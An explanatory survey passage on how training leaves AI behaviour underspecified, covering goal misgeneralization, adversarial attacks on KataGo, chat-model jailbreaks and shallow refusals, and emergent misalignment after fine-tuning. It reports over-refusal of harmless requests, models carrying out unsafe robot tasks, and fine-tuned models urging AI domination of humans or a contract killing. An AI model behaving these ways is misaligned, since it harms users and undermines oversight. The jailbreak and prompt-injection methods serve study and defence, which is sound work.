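In CoinRun, a simple video game, a figure runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The figure always started on the left and the coin was always at the right end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a goal other than the intended one.

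An agent that ignores the coin still touches it fairly often by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive.

Two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same experience. Langosco and colleagues also built levels with an end wall that the figure could pass through, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

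The agents behaved alike across random seeds, so the cause was probably an inductive bias rather than chance. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the training reward favoured neither colour nor shape.

In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. This happened even though going for the coin would raise average training reward by only about 1 per cent, if an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about half of those levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level could find coins anywhere in it. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of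 cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

If the informative levels are much rarer, they barely affect the average reward. Suppose one level in 10,000 separates the two goals. Ignoring the coin then lowers the average reward by at most 0.01 per cent, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative based on regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Minimizing the largest expected regret gives a rare level as much weight as a common one. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In its experiments, regret-based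 methods were less prone to the problem than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In a two-player game, the opponent helps choose the situations a player faces. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, for years the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play, playing both sides of its training games. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. By one estimate, it is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move.

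Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started with random weights and played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn during the attack. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights. Because a random player would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, they started with early versions of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they moved to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

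### A dispute about scoring

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered a few doomed stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ends a game of Go. The computer scored the board under rules that count an area containing stones of both colours as nobody's territory, so KataGo lost.

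Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would then have won. But KataGo still made a real mistake, because the games used rules on which it had trained, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The mistake was shallow, however, and this adversary could no longer beat KataGo once KataGo used 32 visits.

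To test the objection, the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this modified KataGo and got a different adversary, which wins by capturing a huge group of stones. Captured stones leave the board under any scoring rule. The new adversary also beat the original, unmodified KataGo:

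| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, at points where it could still have avoided losing. It chose a losing move in all five.

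The adversary plays poorly against other opponents. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, himself a novice, also beat it. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

### Rings of stones

The adversary first makes a small group that looks dead inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring for most of this time, and even someone who had played for a few months might see how. But its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

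The researchers tested whether the ring itself caused the error. In several positions, they broke the ring by changing or moving one or two stones, which left the best move the same and changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. The network's developer, David Wu, suggested that it had learned a local method for judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large ring-shaped groups. For example, a method that adds up a group's escape routes from stone to stone might count some of them twice when the stones form a ring.

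People can exploit the error without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would hardly ever let a human professional lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when both used 100,000 visits. The adversary, which had not trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, won 8 of 132 games against the former and 5 of 142 against the latter. These win rates are low, but strong human players almost never beat these programs.

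### Why self-play did not correct the error

Self-play did not protect KataGo from such attacks, even though it trains the program against an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. An idealized form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in Go, with the players alternating colours, is a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. KataGo beats nearly everyone, but it was nowhere near such a strategy.

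Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, think the likely reason is that KataGo trained only against itself, so its opponent had the same strengths and evaluated positions the same way. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the opponent seldom tries to surround it, and the captures that would correct the estimate are rare. The rules of Go determine who wins every position, but the training games contained too few of these positions for the network to learn the answer.

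Blind spots in self-play may come from a network's inductive bias as well as from missing data. The bias seems to fit the game badly in Nim, where players take turns removing objects from several heaps. The best move depends on whether certain counts are odd or even. A single object can change the answer, so part of the position gives the network no useful hint. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained a similar program on Nim, and it missed some winning moves and had more trouble on larger boards.

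### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo on the known attack in December 2022. He started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings, a mild form of adversarial training, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it beat KataGo again with a slightly different ring.

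Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. For the first, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If convolution had caused the trouble with rings, the transformer should have avoided it.

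| Program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | Original ring attack | 1,600 | 0% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
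| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

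The adversaries' win rates against KataGo's own versions rise from 47 to 75 per cent, but the researchers trained a different adversary for each version, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat. Every defence stopped or nearly stopped the attacks it was trained on, but none withstood an adversary trained afterwards.

Most of the new attacks still used rings. They differed in the size and place of the ring or in the stones inside it, and a person could easily defend against them, often by capturing the small group inside. KataGo's network appears to have learned the particular shapes but not the general principle. A new kind of attack, the "gift" attack, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the obvious recapture would repeat an earlier state of the board, which the rules forbid. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with that rule and its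 network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

The transformer result shows that the weakness does not require convolution. At 32,768 visits, the transformer played at roughly the level of top human players, so it was weaker than KataGo, and a much deeper one might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that this network was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

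The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Across the nine rounds, attacking also took 18 times as much computation as defending against known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Such training may weaken ordinary play, since the program that came out of the nine rounds lost 66 per cent of its games to the version it started from. But ordinary strength and resistance to attack don't inherently conflict. A perfect Go player would win ordinary games and also save its rings, and KataGo's official versions grew stronger while they trained on ring positions.

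### Average strength and the worst case

Like a language model's average loss, a Go program's average win rate gives little weight to rare situations. If a dangerous ring appears in one game in 100,000, losing every such game lowers the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. Neither self-play results nor a rating earned against ordinary opponents would reveal the weakness. But an opponent who can create a ring in nearly every game reduces the program's overall win rate to roughly its win rate in games with rings. Even an average far above human level therefore puts no useful lower limit on the program's performance against an opponent who can choose the situation.

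KataGo has these weaknesses even though Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The attacker can only make legal moves, the rules define winning exactly, and the program is far stronger than any person. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses until the team trained an opponent to do so.

Training against a wider range of opponents seems to help, but it hasn't removed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods on a two-player task, including some that keep a population of agents and train new ones to beat the others. Each finished agent was then frozen and an exploiter was trained against it, much as Wang and colleagues had done with KataGo. Agents from nearly all the two-player methods were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but the exploiter eventually won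 more than half its games against every one.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that can remove some of the agent's possible moves, which a Go opponent cannot do. In a family of small poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a program is safe, because a different attack may succeed. If Tseng and colleagues had tried only their new adversary, which won 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, the nine-round KataGo would have looked nearly safe. But their ninth-round adversary beat the same program in 59 per cent of games at that number of visits, which proved that it still had a weakness.

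## Chat models asked in ways their safety training did not cover

A chat model's safety training, like KataGo's self-play, covers a limited range of situations, and people can ask for things in many other ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, from which it picks up languages, file formats, programming and some knowledge that people could use to do harm. Developers then use a far smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own replies, and a reward based on people's judgements makes the preferred kind more likely.

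*SG-Bench* (2024) points out that safety data can't include every type of prompt a model will receive in use. Pretraining may have enabled the model to answer a type that is missing, but no safety example has taught it to refuse. It may still refuse if it generalizes from the examples it saw, but the training score doesn't depend on whether it does.

### Two reasons why refusals fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model help with something its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, for example by including a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses. The second is mismatched generalization, in which a harmful request comes in a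 form that pretraining covered but safety training did not, such as an unusual encoding or output format. The model can interpret the request, but answers it as if it were harmless.

Of mismatched generalization and competing objectives, only the first is underspecification, because models with equal training and held-out scores can still differ in whether they refuse harmful requests in an unfamiliar format. When objectives compete, training favours particular replies to the prompt, but those replies are incompatible. The outcome then depends on how much weight the developers gave each aim, so this failure is closer to a structural conflict.

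Wei and colleagues separated the causes by changing one part of a prompt at a time. When they kept the harmful request but swapped the instruction that clashed with refusing for a neutral one, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers, so the clash must have caused the failure. For encoded requests, encoding the input mattered more than encoding the output, which suggests that unfamiliar input was the main cause. Another test is to add safety examples of the missing kind to the training data. If the model then refuses without becoming less helpful elsewhere, the original training was compatible with a better model than the one it produced.

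In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these two causes on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests they tried, including every request taken from the developers' own safety testing. The researchers argue that larger models won't solve either problem. Size doesn't remove a conflict between objectives, and a larger model understands more kinds of input, so more of them fall outside its safety training unless that training expands too. They conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

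### Requests to a robot

Frontier models still have such gaps, which can appear even without clever prompts. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when asked in text for instructions. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 25 per cent of the time if they wrote code for it and 19 per cent if they directed its grippers from camera images. Six of the models also directed the grippers of a physical robot, and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials.

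The researchers gave some models a list of the objects, because a model can't be expected to refuse to heat a pressurized can without information about its contents. Models that had the list and only described a plan for the robot refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples and refused to put a lithium power bank into water in 68 of 70. Models that had the same list but controlled the grippers never refused either task.

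The models could identify the danger, since they mentioned it when asked in text. Yet they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 physical robot runs in which they complied with the burner task. This fits mismatched generalization, since text examples can teach a model to refuse in text without teaching it to act safely with a robot. Other failures came from poor vision (GPT-6 Sol never recognized a doll as a doll), which is a lack of ability rather than underspecification. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only one wording for each task and another AI model labelled the simulated trials.

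### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Safety training can also leave the later part of a reply poorly constrained. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that it mainly changes the first few tokens. ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its three outstanding papers.

The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base models, which had only been through pretraining. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started the base models' replies with such words and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

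| Opening words | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Pretraining had already made the base models likely to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training could therefore make replies safe by changing only their opening words.

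"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" paired each instruction with a harmful answer. At every token of the answer, it measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of the safety-trained model and those of its base model. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. When a reply by Llama-2-7B-Chat already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. With forty tokens, the figure was 57 per cent.

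This shallow solution satisfies the training objective because a model writes one token after another, so that

P(harmful reply) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

If training lowers the probability of a harmful beginning from 0.5 to 0.0001, the probability of the whole harmful reply falls 5,000-fold, even if the model is still certain to continue once it has begun. Nothing in ordinary safety training requires the probability of continuing to fall as well. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. A half-written harmful reply, like the prompt abaa in the two-rule language, therefore has almost no weight in the training score, and what follows it depends on what the model learned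 in pretraining.

A model can pass an ordinary held-out test of refusals with a reply that doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal, one fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural safety reply written for each prompt. The models learned both fixed sentences within about a hundred training steps and reproduced them almost perfectly on harmful prompts they had not seen.

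### Why the later words learn less

Training on refusals teaches the model little beyond their opening words. The loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives the correct token, so training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − q. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, 1 − q is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, the model might give a later word a probability of 0.98, which makes 1 − q only 0.02.

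Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a general version of this. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is at most a constant times √(2ε). But in two Llama models, they measured probabilities of only around 0.5 for later tokens. At that level the gradient is still about half its maximum, so a weak training signal can explain only part of the shallowness.

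Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also blame weak gradients, but for a different reason. Early tokens influence all the later predictions, while later tokens depend on long chains of computation that dilute the training signal. They treated a token as a sign of unfinished learning if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content.

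### Training past the opening words

Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful reply and a refusal. Half the time, they trained it to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful reply and trained it to break off and refuse. Ordinary data don't contain replies that switch to a refusal partway through, because such text is incoherent. The researchers also trained the model to keep its original answers to harmless instructions.

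With five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and with forty it fell from 57 to 4.5 per cent. When changing how randomly the model picks its words was used as another way to get past the opening, the rate fell from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent. The model's score for general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming hardly changed.

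This result makes Wei and colleagues' two causes harder to separate. A prompt that makes refusing awkward may get the model past the opening words of its reply through competing objectives, but the model then continues because safety training never covered the middle of a harmful reply. That part of the failure was underspecification, since further examples corrected much of it with few drawbacks.

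Bach and colleagues trained models to give lower scores to the tokens that the base model favoured in harmful contexts. They then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply and counted how often the models continued harmfully, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 |

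Scores on a standard knowledge test changed by less than one point. Before the extra training, the three newer models failed much more often than Llama-2, so the problem isn't limited to one old model. The results don't show why the method works. Most of the tokens it penalizes are harmless on their own, so it may mainly push the model away from its pretraining behaviour in general.

The order of the safety examples also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented them in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Suppression between token positions 20 and 100 averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 after standard training.

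Models also seem to detect harm even when they fail to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it into harmful replies. The longer the reply, the better the model's internal state at the marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The models then gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7 per cent of harmful requests, up from nearly zero. The internal signal for refusing had survived, but the signal for complying had become stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals. The link from detecting harm to refusing seems to be fragile, and training needs to establish it in every situation where the model should refuse.

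### Refusing harmless requests

The same gap can make a model refuse harmless requests. Harmful intent and alarming words often occur together in safety examples, like the two inputs that always agreed in the two-weight model. A model that refuses because of the words fits the examples as well as one that refuses because of the intent, but it will also refuse someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program.

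*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traced over-refusal to harmless elements of this kind in the harmful training examples. It extracted these elements and used them to write harmless requests, so that the model had to distinguish an alarming phrase from a harmful purpose. Training on these requests reduced over-refusal with far fewer examples than the usual sets of harmless requests contain. General instructions are less useful because they seldom contain the phrases that trigger refusals. The matched examples serve the same purpose as the single example (1, 0) in the two-weight model.

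Chat models rarely answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones when the prompts are familiar. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports harmless responses to 98.76 per cent of single harmful requests, compared with 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 99.78 per cent in Anthropic's tests, but it refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Most of those refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking, where harmless questions use many of the same words as harmful ones.

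Some chat models become safer but less helpful. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Safety and helpfulness can therefore improve together, which suggests that part of the trade-off came from underspecification rather than structural conflict.

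Astra is also a more capable model, so its safety training may not explain all of its improvement. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison, in which OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most useful reply that stays within the safety rules. OpenAI also compared two released models that differed in many other ways, and found patterns generally similar to those in the controlled comparison. This gives some support to comparisons between released models, though it doesn't settle what caused Astra's improvement.

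### Attacks as training examples

Training on examples of half-written harmful replies, or of harmless requests with alarming words, constrains the model in cases that earlier training did not cover. But someone first has to work out which kind of example is missing. Adversarial training automates part of that search, as it did for images and Go. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find prompts that make a model misbehave, and trains the model to respond correctly to them.

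One target is indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or document that an AI agent reads contains instructions meant to divert it from the user's request. On OpenAI's automated test, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

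OpenAI reported in a September 2026 post that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in the system card put older models at a disadvantage because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns and were "quite different" from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in these tests.

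These are stronger tests of generalization than repeating known attacks, but OpenAI still chose the attackers. KataGo also learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, but new ones still beat it. A new kind of task can also differ greatly from a new chat attack. All seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, including Astra, refused less often when they controlled a robot.

### Reasoning before the reply

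Another approach is to train models to reason about written rules before they reply. OpenAI trains its models to think before answering and says this helps them follow its policies. A rule about intent could apply to any request the model understands, whatever its format. That would help with mismatched generalization because the safety check would use the same abilities the model uses to answer, as Wei and colleagues recommended.

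*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and then an explicit decision before it continues. Ordinary safety training concentrates the differences between the trained and untrained model in the first words of a refusal. With this method, the differences spread across the assessment, are largest near the decision, and fade after it. The safeguard is therefore better placed but does not extend through the whole reply, so the rest of the reply depends on the decision being right.

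Measurements give mixed evidence that reasoning about safety itself makes replies safer. Bach and colleagues gave Qwen-3-8B the beginning of a harmful reply to each of 384 requests and counted how often it explicitly considered safety. Before their extra training, it did so in 145 replies, 136 of which were still harmful. Afterwards it did so in 231 replies, of which 35, or 15 per cent, were harmful. But replies without such reasoning had also become much safer, with 28 of 153, or 18 per cent, harmful. Because both kinds of reply became safer, the increase in reasoning can't account for most of the improvement. The training also didn't use written rules, so the experiment tests the effect of deliberation but not of such rules.

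A rule also has no effect unless the model recognizes that it applies. The robot models had learned that a pressurized can might explode, but none mentioned this while complying with the burner task. Training on reasoning adds constraints that may cover more cases than a fixed list of refusals, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will account for the relevant danger.

### Classifiers around the model

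A protective classifier is a separate model that screens requests, replies or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It catches failures without changing the chat model's own behaviour, so the underspecification that produced them remains. OpenAI runs Astra's jailbreak tests without its classifiers, so the figures above measure the model alone. When the model is in use, OpenAI adds classifiers and then searches for signs of abuse afterwards.

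Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September, it reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin for that model, so its classifiers still block some harmless requests, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. They are more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's.

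False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful request but also blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more unusual attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

A second layer helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. If a model answers 8.5 per cent of the attacks in a test, and a classifier independently misses 5 per cent, only about 0.4 per cent get through both. But classifiers also learn from limited examples, and they can learn the wrong cue. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a guard model that relies on refusal wording as a sign of safety. An attacker may get past both layers with a kind of input that neither the chat model's training nor the classifier's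 covered.

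## Narrow fine-tuning that changed behaviour on unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a finished chat model on a few thousand examples of one task can change its answers to unrelated questions, even though developers often expect the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning also changed the model's answer on an input that was not among the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial chat model from OpenAI, to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

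### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account. The training set contained 6,000 coding requests, none of which mentioned security. Each answer was code with a security hole, without any comment or warning. For example, when a user asked for a function that copies a file, the function provided also let everyone on the computer change the copy.

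After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on coding requests outside the training set. The researchers then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some answers it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested a contract killing to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the researchers selected the questions, these rates don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

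Three control experiments narrow down the cause. In the first, the researchers kept the 6,000 requests but replaced the answers with secure code. This model did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.

For the second control, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model typically still refused openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals that Guo and colleagues produced with 100 harmless examples.

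The third control used the same insecure code as the main experiment, but the users explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Similar misalignment did not appear, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. An assistant that hides a security hole from the user looks malicious, while one that supplies faulty code on request looks helpful. The control fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it changed the wording of the requests along with the apparent intent.

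A base model, which has had no chat training, also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, so chat training is not the cause. The model responded to every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web-programming task. This setup makes the model's misalignment harder to distinguish from insecure coding.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

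A model could predict the answers in the 6,000 examples equally well by learning either "write insecure code when asked for code" or "behave badly in general". A held-out test of more coding requests would not show which rule it had learned. In the security-class version, the examples also fit the rule "do what the user asks". GPT-4o already followed that rule, so it could fit those examples with less change to its behaviour elsewhere.

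The choice between the narrow rule and the broad one doesn't seem to be random. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that fit the narrow examples at least as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong candidate. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) cite Anna Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind. Both results point to an inductive bias in favour of the broad rule. They could also mean that the narrow rule fits the examples slightly worse, which would make the problem partly a structural conflict.

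Stopping the training early does not separate writing insecure code from the change in answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues tracked Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during fine-tuning. The model began to write insecure code before step 40, and at about that step its answers to unrelated questions became distinguishable from those of a control model trained on secure code. Both tendencies then kept growing.

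### A character from the pretraining text

One explanation for the broad rule is that the model already represents it as a character. Pretraining text includes many villains and con artists, and a model that predicts their words well presumably represents what they have in common. Fine-tuning could then fit the examples by strengthening such a character, which would behave badly on every subject.

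In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, so the effect is not specific to code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

They then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list down into a few components, called features, from a collection of 2.1 million. They took 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning and tested each by adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one that they named "toxic persona"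 made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding reasoning models for wrong answers without showing them any examples. A reward is a single number and carries little information, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were taking on a character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

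Later studies looked for the origin of such features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning four open models on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers traced the features back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

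If researchers extracted these features only from models that were already misaligned, emergent misalignment could still be causing the features rather than resulting from them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists. The loss of good features may also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies several features that weakened during fine-tuning and shows that strengthening them again can realign the model.

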